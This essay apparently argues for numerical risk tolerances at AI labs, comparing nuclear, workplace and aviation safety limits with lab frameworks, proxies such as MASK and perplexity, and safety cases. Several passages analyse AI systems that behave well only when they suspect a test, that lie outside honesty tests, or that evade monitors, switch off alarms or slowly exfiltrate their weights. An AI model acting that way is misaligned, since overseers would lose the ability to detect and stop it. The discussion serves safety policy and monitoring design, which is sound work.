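If every American plant only just met the benchmark, the fleet would have about a 43% chance of at least one core damage accident over sixty years, and a 5% or 6% chance of a large early release. That falls short of the NRC's 1986 policy, which aimed for reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe accident of this kind. Actual plants may do better than the benchmark, and the commissioners noted in 1990 that a sample of them beat the health objectives. But with a limit only on each unit, the total risk still grows as operators add units. A lab should therefore state how much total risk it will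 accept in a year from everything it runs, since a limit on each model would let it double the danger by releasing twice as many.

### What the goals can compel

None of these numbers is a legal requirement. NRC staff later wrote that the 1986 policy statement "was not a regulation", though it influenced what the agency did. In 1990 the commissioners refused to use the numerical objectives as licensing standards, because estimates of reactor risk were still too uncertain. They also declined to use them to define "adequate protection". The NRC still decides case by case whether a plant provides adequate protection, and it presumes that a plant complying with its ordinary rules does.

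The numbers matter more when the NRC or a plant wants to change something. The NRC can generally force an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection only if the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost, and staff use core damage frequency to screen proposed changes. When a plant above either of the machinery limits requests certain changes to its license, the NRC expects those changes to reduce the risk of core damage or a release, or at least not increase it.

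The advisory committee also suggested that the NRC use the goals to judge its regulations, not individual plants. If plants that followed all the rules were, as a group, riskier than the goals allowed, then the rules were too weak. This approach would suit AI well, because a regulator could use it to test labs' safety policies without a precise estimate of the risk from any one model.

The goals also leave out what the NRC couldn't measure. It set no goal for land contamination, even after Chernobyl and Fukushima, so an accident at a plant that meets every goal could still make a county uninhabitable. It excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring the risk.

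### Other regulators' limits

In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, and OSHA thought 1 was the lowest level industry could feasibly achieve. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in what is usually called the *Benzene* case. The lead opinion held that OSHA first had to show a "significant risk" at the existing level. In its examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor was.

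Those examples are a million times apart, and the justices left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a working life as its guide. Spread over 45 years, that is about 2 in 100,000 a year, or eleven times the NRC's cancer limit for people living near a reactor. The case interprets one statute, but if Congress also made an AI regulator prove a significant risk before acting, the regulator might have to wait for an accident.

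Aviation uses a much smaller number. American rules require any failure condition that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely to be "extremely improbable", which Federal Aviation Administration guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers derived this figure from accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so the engineers set a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all systems combined. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, so one in a billion is the limit for each condition, not the overall chance of a crash.

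British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under Health and Safety Executive guidance, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is generally unacceptable above about 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between those levels, the employer has to keep looking for improvements, which avoids rewarding anyone for stopping exactly at the limit. But if the harm is the death of everyone on Earth, almost no cost is grossly disproportionate, and the principle may simply mean that a lab should not build the system.

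In all these cases, the binding law states the standard in words, and the number appears in guidance or as an example. Regulators presumably prefer this arrangement because they can revise guidance as they learn. The arrangement also means that an operator who misses the number has not necessarily broken the law.

### Where the labs stand

AI labs mostly refer to acceptable risk without putting a number on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on testing for and managing catastrophic risks from its models. In a foreword to the report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, calls risk management frameworks around the world "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

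The companies' frameworks typically rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a decision. A lab might set one at the point where a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders can then see what the lab is watching for, but not how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the lab stopped. For this reason, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these frameworks, scores risk tolerance as a separate item.

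Anthropic publishes detailed assessments of its risks but rates them in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it used the same label, "very low", for Claude Mythos Preview, though it judged the risk "higher than for previous models".

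In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that none of the four ratings went above "low", although one rose after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

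In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that its claims support a rating of "very low" but that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. That is a reasonable precaution, but a reader can't tell how much of the change in rating came from greater danger and how much from less confidence. An estimate such as "probably 1 in 10,000, and almost certainly below 1 in 100" would show the two separately.

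In the same report, Anthropic expresses each part of the risk as the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, multiplied by the harm expected if it does and by the fraction of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. But it describes most of these terms with words like "low", which can't be multiplied. If the first and last terms are both "low", their product is 1 in 100 if "low" means 1 in 10, and 1 in a million if it means 1 in 1,000.

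Outside reviewers also have trouble checking such ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined another "very low" rating in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, this one for the danger of AI automating research and development. It concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. But METR could not have shown the rating to be false, because "very low" doesn't rule out any particular number.

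### The case against a number

The most obvious objection is that superintelligence has no accident record. Reactors had few accidents to learn from in 1986 either, but engineers knew how often pumps and valves failed and could combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for a model's motives, and the numbers that exist are opinions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those judgments are worth knowing, but nobody can check them the way an inspector checks a pump's record.

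This is a good argument against trusting estimates of the risk, but a weaker one against stating a tolerance, which is a decision about how much risk to accept. A lab can set a tolerance before it can measure the risk reliably, although the people bound by it may not take it very seriously until then.

Precise numbers can also be badly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. Analysts originally calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah. After recalculation, the estimate fell to twice as likely. A lab with a commercial reason to want a lower number would probably find ways to revise its own estimates downward.

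But an error of that size matters only if the estimate is close to the limit. If a regulator applied the NRC's prompt-death goal to a system whose only possible accident would kill everyone, the chance of that accident could not exceed 5 in 10 million a year. The MIT panel's estimate of 10% over five years is about 2% a year for a single kind of risk. Most of the catastrophes the experts had in mind would presumably fall far short of extinction, but if even one in a thousand killed everyone, the risk would be about 40 times the limit. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of six, as the one for Watts Bar apparently was, and the risk would still exceed the limit.

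A harder objection is that some AI risks come from adversaries, who adapt to safeguards in a way that mechanical failures, such as a stuck valve, do not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in a safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts can get past a model's safeguards about half the time. Even if attackers learned nothing from one attempt to the next, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The probability of failure therefore depends on how hard people try, which can change suddenly. The model itself may also be an adversary. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a failure rate measured in tests may not hold in real use.

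The best reply is probably to limit something narrower, such as how often a skilled team with 200 hours and full knowledge of the safeguards can break them. This rate isn't the probability of a catastrophe, but someone can check it. The NRC's treatment of sabotage is a precedent for leaving adversaries out of the main risk figure, provided the lab discloses this.

Another objection, which labs are less likely to make in public, is that an honest number might look monstrous. A company that accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would be accepting 800,000 expected deaths a year, a figure its lawyers would not want published. But a lab that runs the same system without stating a number has accepted the same risk, and the people exposed to it have had no chance to object.

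Stating a tolerance as a number also makes it harder to weaken quietly. Anthropic could describe a growing risk as "very low" for months because the phrase had no defined upper limit. If it had published a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and later changed it to 1 in 1,000, anybody could have seen that it was accepting ten times the risk. On balance, a number seems better, as long as it is a rough ceiling set by someone other than the lab and nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

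### Why testing can't prove that a catastrophe is rare

If a regulator sets a ceiling on risk, the natural next step is to test the system many times and see whether it ever fails. If it never does, the statistical "rule of three" estimates how high the failure rate could still plausibly be.

Let p be the unknown probability of failure in each trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

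(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.95%. The tester can't say with the same confidence that the rate is zero, or even below 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 100 trials about 37% of the time.

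Under the same rule, supporting a limit of p takes 3/p trials without a failure. Supporting the NRC's core damage benchmark by experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000, and several have had core meltdowns. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Both industries combine evidence about parts with an argument about how the parts fit together, rather than relying on this kind of testing.

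A lab can run an AI model through a million simulated tasks fairly cheaply. If the model does nothing catastrophic in any of them, its failure rate is below about 3 in a million per task. But a popular model might perform a billion tasks a day, so a rate below that limit could still mean about 3,000 catastrophes a day. To support a limit of one catastrophe in a thousand years, the lab would need roughly a quadrillion trials without a catastrophe (3 × 365,000 days × 1 billion tasks).

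Even a quadrillion trials might not be enough, because they would not be independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), so all copies share the same flaws. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a million clean results provide little more evidence than one. And the lab can't run real trials of the worst outcomes, because there would be no chance to try again after a failure.

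Testing is still good at finding common failures. Three thousand clean trials are enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and one catastrophic failure can be enough to show that a system isn't ready. A lab could also try what the NRC did when it separated core damage from containment failure, and test each barrier by itself. Suppose 3,000 trials show that a model attempts something dangerous less than once in 1,000 tasks, and 3,000 more show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Multiplied together, the two bounds give one in a million, from 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. (The confidence drops a little, to at least 90% that both bounds hold.)

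The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is as good at catching the model's real attempts as it is at catching those in the test. A capable model trying to get past the monitor would wait until the monitor was likely to miss it, and both barriers would then fail together. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this. The lab would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The safety case would have to explain why a single clever model could not defeat both barriers at once.

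## Choosing evidence that can stand in for safety

A lab that can't measure the chance of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to continue a training run or release a model, so it bases the decision on a proxy for safety that it can measure. People argue less about the proxy than about the wording of the mandate, but the proxy probably has more influence on what happens, because staff work on whatever the lab measures.

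### How a proxy gets adopted

Organizations often choose a proxy for reasons that have little to do with how well it tracks the goal. The number may already exist or be easy to produce. Managers like numbers they can improve themselves. They also want one they can defend to a board or a legislature, so they favor numbers that look objective and that similar organizations already use. Police response times have all of these advantages, even though a street where police arrive quickly can still be dangerous. The dispatch system already records them, a chief can shorten them by buying more cars, and few city councils would object to police arriving sooner.

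Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare AI models, appeal to labs for the same reasons. Researchers publish many of them for free, a lab can run most of them quickly, and its engineers know how to raise a score. Capability thresholds are a similar compromise. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, explains why companies use them more than any other kind of threshold for biological risk. A model's capabilities are a better proxy for risk than the computing power that went into it, and companies can measure them more easily than risk itself.

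Regulators can make the problem worse. Wilson noticed that as government supervised private schools and hospitals more closely, they had to care more about crude proxies because the government did. If an AI regulator asks every lab for a benchmark score, the labs will produce one whether or not it is good evidence of safety.

A lab can choose a proxy partly for convenience, since it learns nothing from a measurement it can't carry out. But someone should check whether the proxy's score could improve while safety got worse. Many proxies fail this test even before anyone tries to game them, and measures become less reliable once people treat them as targets.

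### Small measures, before and after

Wilson preferred measuring one troubled bar or street to compiling citywide figures, partly because broader statistics show so little about how the police affect people's lives. He argued in his 1993 essay that improved national crime statistics would still show very little of this, and would show it too late. He considered statistics for a single precinct hardly better.

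The police first have to choose where to work. Wilson wanted them to ask how bad the disorder is in a neighborhood and how far a feasible amount of effort could reduce it. Some neighborhoods keep order with almost no help from the police, and others are almost beyond help, so the effort should go to those in between. The measurements are simple, such as the number of calls for help from one address. If the police use a telephone survey, they should dial numbers at random, so that the sample isn't limited to people who like talking to them. The results may contradict the citywide figures, because life on one street can improve while the city's crime rate rises.

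Taking the measurement twice is what connects it to something the police did. If a bar has twelve brawls a month, that could be anyone's fault. If it has three after officers persuade the owner to close earlier, they have some evidence that the earlier closing helped. (They would have better evidence if they had also counted brawls at a similar bar that they left alone, since people may fight less in winter.)

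A lab could use the same method on a monitor, software that watches what an AI agent does and flags anything dangerous. Suppose the lab plants 200 attempts to switch off a security log and the monitor misses 40. Engineers retrain the monitor and plant 200 new attempts, and it misses 10. The miss rate has dropped from 20% to 5%, and the lab knows that retraining caused the drop. If the lab had averaged this result with 49 others into a safety score, the score would have moved by 0.3 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

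Wilson also admired executives who spend time "soaking and poking", which means wandering around and looking into corners. The nearest equivalent in a lab is a manager who reads fifty randomly chosen agent transcripts every week. This is a good way to find problems that no test covers, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. Wilson expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to do any of this, and the same may be true of lab executives.

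### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

A safeguard's score means little on its own because it doesn't measure how dangerous the model would be without the safeguard. The usual remedy is to pair the score with a measure of the model's capabilities, so that if the model can do X, the safeguard must achieve Y. SaferAI calls the capability measure a key risk indicator and the safeguard measure a key control indicator.

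The lab's risk tolerance determines what Y has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups a year try to use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. Without safeguards, the model raises each group's chance of success by 2 percentage points, which means two extra successful attacks a year. If the lab will accept one extra attack every ten years, or 0.1 a year, its safeguards have to stop this share of the groups:

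required share = 1 − tolerance / (groups × added chance of success)

1 − 0.1 / (100 × 0.02) = 95%

Now suppose the next model is more capable and adds 10 percentage points. The requirement becomes

1 − 0.1 / (100 × 0.10) = 99%

If the lab improved its safeguards from 95% to 98% in the meantime, it could truthfully report its best result ever, even though the expected number of extra attacks had doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. Only the other measure in the pair could have revealed this decline in safety. Stopping 98% of groups is also much harder than blocking 98% of requests, because a group whose request fails can reword it and try again.

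Labs have adopted this structure but left out many of the numbers. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum describes these as capabilities that would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient safeguards". One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and use weapons of mass destruction. Labs can at least test for this capability, but the word "sufficient" leaves the required safeguards undefined.

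*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed one. The paper warns that labs may race to the bottom without a common minimum.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

One of the most important thresholds concerns AI that does AI research, because systems that improve their successors could progress faster than people can check them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the thing to avoid is "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Anthropic has changed its definition of this threshold several times.

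In October 2024, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set the threshold at the ability either to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or to dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which means growth in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this adjusted computing power had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean a factor of 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. In March 2025, it split the two abilities into separate thresholds, with stricter security for the second.

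The first threshold is harder to check than it sounds, even though Anthropic employs junior researchers and can see what they do. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, and Anthropic relied instead on the survey of 16 employees that METR found inadequate. None of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, but they could have given the same answer whether Claude could do half of a junior researcher's job or 95% of it. Once Claude takes over the routine work, Anthropic will also presumably expect its new hires to do something harder, which will raise the threshold.

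Later that month, Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher threshold in the same rewrite that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new threshold is AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, Anthropic kept the idea of compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

Faster progress is closer to what people fear, but this number could also improve while safety got worse. A shortage of chips might hold progress below twice the old pace while AI did nearly all the research and hardly anyone supervised it. The measurement also comes late, because it takes a year to observe a year of doubled progress. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, technical staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but Anthropic judged that this was still well short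 of doubling progress. That may be right, since research needs computing power as well as labor, but outsiders have no good way to check how a gain in productivity translates into faster progress.

By December, Kaplan was recommending that labs track how much AI speeds up AI research alongside several other measures, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. None of Anthropic's definitions has measured human oversight, even though a lack of oversight is half of what Kaplan wants to avoid. A lab could measure the share of AI-written changes to its training code that a person reviews before the code runs. If that share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the danger would have grown whether or not progress had doubled.

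### xAI's honesty score

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a much simpler proxy. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, its criterion for the risk of losing control of a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created MASK to separate lying from ignorance. A tester first asks the model a question neutrally to establish what it believes, then gives it a reason to say something else, for example by telling it to act as the publicist of a company with an embarrassing secret. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its earlier answer, but only as mistaken if it repeats a wrong one.

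MASK is a clever test of honesty, which is relevant to control because a lab can't supervise a model that lies about what it has done. But a model could score perfectly by frankly telling its operators that it doesn't intend to shut down. A model could also recognize the test, answer truthfully during it, and lie elsewhere. In both cases the score would improve while the risk of losing control grew.

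xAI also put the limit in a strange place, since it allowed a model to lie almost half the time. Grok 4, its main model when it published the framework, scored 43%. In November 2025 Grok 4.1 scored 49% in its reasoning mode, so dishonesty had risen by six points and the model still passed. A criterion that lets a lab release a less honest model without any further explanation isn't doing much work.

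xAI's criterion had very little to do with the outcome it was supposed to prevent, but it was public and numerical, so an outsider could run the benchmark and see whether a model had failed. That made it an operational goal by Wilson's standard, and a better one than anything in the other labs' mission statements.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a proxy for how capable models are, which labs could use to decide when to slow down. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In general,

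perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. The average inside the brackets is the pretraining loss, which in this example is ln 8, or about 2.08. Lower values mean better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, perplexity tracks the intelligence behind a model's separate abilities. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5, even though they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

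Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built a broader proposal on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Perplexity, alongside other tests, would help to place a model against the thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the essay specifies neither the first cutoff nor the evidence a lab would need to pass. In a commentary that shares the essay's title, Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That's a little harsh for a first proposal, but it's fair as long as the thresholds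 have no numbers.

A model can become more dangerous while its perplexity stays the same, as OpenAI's own models have. A high perplexity, which under this proxy means a model is still below the limit, can therefore be falsely reassuring. Perplexity covers only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding it for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model. Their losses are nearly identical, but on Anthropic's overall measure of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

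Kaplan works for an OpenAI competitor and uses its capability scores, but OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that these figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A lab tracking only this number would have missed nearly all the progress made in between.

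Kaplan makes two further objections. A lab could very easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards), and it has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the proxy could make AI less safe even if every lab complied with it honestly.

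Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across labs, because companies split text into pieces differently and test on different data. Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which perplexity, so it is hard to say where the first limit should go. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity for the models on OpenAI's graph.

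Even so, perplexity seems worth tracking. It can reveal algorithmic improvements that a limit on computing power would miss, and OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to OpenAI's first check, and a lab could consider it alongside how well its monitors perform.

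### Arguing for safety

Instead of finding a better number, a lab can write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore can't replace a risk tolerance, because the lab must first decide how much risk is acceptable.

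The main parts of a safety case are a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a lab claims that an agent working on its servers can't steal a copy of the model's weights. Its argument is that staff would stop the transfer before it finished, so the lab doesn't need to estimate how likely the agent is to try. The weights take up 2 trillion bytes and the only outside connection carries 10 million bytes a second, so copying them would take 200,000 seconds, or more than two days. An alarm goes off within ten minutes of any unusual transfer, and staff can cut the connection within an hour. The evidence consists of the hardware settings and the results of surprise drills.

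Safety engineers call anything that would break such an argument a defeater. Here, somebody might have added a second connection, or the agent might be able to switch off the alarm or send the weights out so slowly that the transfer doesn't look unusual. A good safety case lists its defeaters and deals with each one. A reader who thinks of a defeater that the lab missed has found something specific to fix, which disputing a rating of "very low" doesn't provide.

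Google DeepMind published one of the clearest examples so far. It claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
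2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

If both steps are true, the claim follows. The evidence for the second step came from tests of the model, which DeepMind released for others to use.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people from SaferAI and other outside organizations, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The paper praises the safety case for its clear structure and its openness about some of its own weak points. But the reviewers couldn't tell what DeepMind meant by "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research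 teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail.

The reviewers' most important objection was to the first step. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases a single change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing stealth.

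The second example is weaker than the first, since a loss of $460 million isn't severe harm under the reviewers' definition. CrowdStrike's update easily meets that definition, with losses of about $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. This counterexample is enough to show that the premise needs more support than a short analogy. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. DeepMind could repair the argument by saying where the model was running and showing that it had no access to any system where one bad change could do that much damage.

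The reviewers also noticed that the case had no defined point at which it would stop being valid, and they wanted it to specify what observation would invalidate it. The argument may depend on the model lacking certain abilities. One of these is situational awareness, which DeepMind is working to increase because it makes a model more useful.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, make a more basic complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers mostly write safety cases about finished models. British nuclear engineers formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the industries that use them start writing the case when they start designing the system and revise it until they retire the system. The York researchers point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because nothing went wrong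 in testing.

The comparison is imperfect because an engine maker chooses every part and knows why it's there, while a lab finds out what its model can do after training it. Careful decisions during development are weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine. But test results are weaker evidence too, because models can increasingly detect tests, so a lab should consider both.

Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that used test evidence to support the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. If a model fails fifty hacking exercises, someone still has to explain why it would also fail at real attacks. It might have failed because the exercises were harder than real attacks, or because it lacked a tool that a criminal would provide.

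The worst outcome of a safety case is "paper safety", where people write the case to approve a decision they have already made. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for its safety case had treated it as paperwork. They assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for decades. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly worried that safety cases are bad for clear thinking, and believes developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

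OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 respond to some of these criticisms. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The safety argument would then begin during development, as the York researchers wanted, although still after pretraining. The journalist 卜淑情 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case has to cover how the lab trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case then writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.

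The dissent report is probably the best part, because it makes someone responsible for finding defeaters. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates the case. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company honestly describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", a standard that would be difficult to violate. Its November follow-up, *Managing frontier AI risk*, extends the discussion of safeguards from research through internal use to public release.

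### When to use a number and when to use an argument

A measure works best when the failure, or something very close to it, happens often enough to count. For example, a lab can measure how long it takes to fix a known security hole, or how often a monitor misses planted attacks, then repeat the measurement next month and compare. A number is also better than a written argument when a decision has to be quick. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert.

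Numbers also make it harder for people to rationalize a decision they want to make. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry group, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc. A clever team that badly wants to release a model can usually write a persuasive argument for doing so, and its reviewers may want the release too.

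An argument is necessary when the failure has never happened, when one flaw could defeat several safeguards at once, or when a model may behave differently because it suspects a test. Most of the catastrophes that a safety mandate is meant to prevent fit this description. The decision to train or release a much more capable model should therefore rest on a safety case, even though checking one is slow. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, or roughly three weeks of full-time work for six people, which a lab could fit into its schedule.

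The lab should then add defeaters, which are numerical limits that void the argument if exceeded. In the stolen-weights example, it could declare the argument void if the alarm takes more than twenty minutes in any monthly drill, or if anyone adds a second connection. Outsiders can find out how long the alarm took even if they can't judge whether the whole argument is sound.

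## Deciding what to fix in advance and what to leave to judgement

A lab that declares its safety case void if an alarm takes more than twenty minutes has made part of a later decision in advance. If it had instead written "if the alarm performs inadequately", someone would have to decide at the time what that meant. Lawyers call a fixed limit like the first a rule, and a condition that needs judgement, like the second, a standard.

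For about three years in the 1990s, Montana's highways had no numerical speed limit during the day, and drivers only had to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and prudent". An officer ticketed one driver for going 85 miles an hour but couldn't tell the court what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the standard as too vague, and the next year the legislature set a limit of 75. That limit is too low for some roads and too high for others, but drivers can tell from the speedometer whether the police have grounds to stop them.

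The best argument for rules is that a threshold set in advance is harder to argue away once a launch is close. The best argument for standards, which leave more to judgement, is that the people who write a rule can't foresee every case. Suppose a lab promises to pause any agent whose monitor misses more than 5% of planted attacks. The rule would pause an agent whose monitor misses 6% of attacks, all of them trivial, but allow one whose monitor misses 4%, all of them attempts to copy the model's weights. A competent engineer using their own judgement would probably get both cases right.

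### Evidence for precise goals

Psychologists have tested specific, difficult goals with more than 40,000 participants on over 100 tasks. In a typical experiment, one group gets a hard target, such as a number of anagrams to solve, and another is told only "do your best". Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the theory behind this work, reported in a 2002 review that people with specific, difficult goals did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, depending on the meta-analysis (a study that pools many others). That would move an average performer to between the 66th and 79th percentile.

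Locke and Latham say this holds only when the person is committed to the goal, able to reach it, and free of conflicting goals. The last condition is awkward for a lab that wants both safety and speed. *A meta-analytic study of the effects of goal setting on task performance*, which pooled research from 1966 to 1984, also found that the benefit of specific, hard goals differed between laboratory and field studies. Randomized trials that used goals to change people's behavior, with 16,523 participants, show a smaller average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. Goals in those trials worked especially well when people set them publicly, so a lab that keeps its targets in internal documents may lose some of the benefit.

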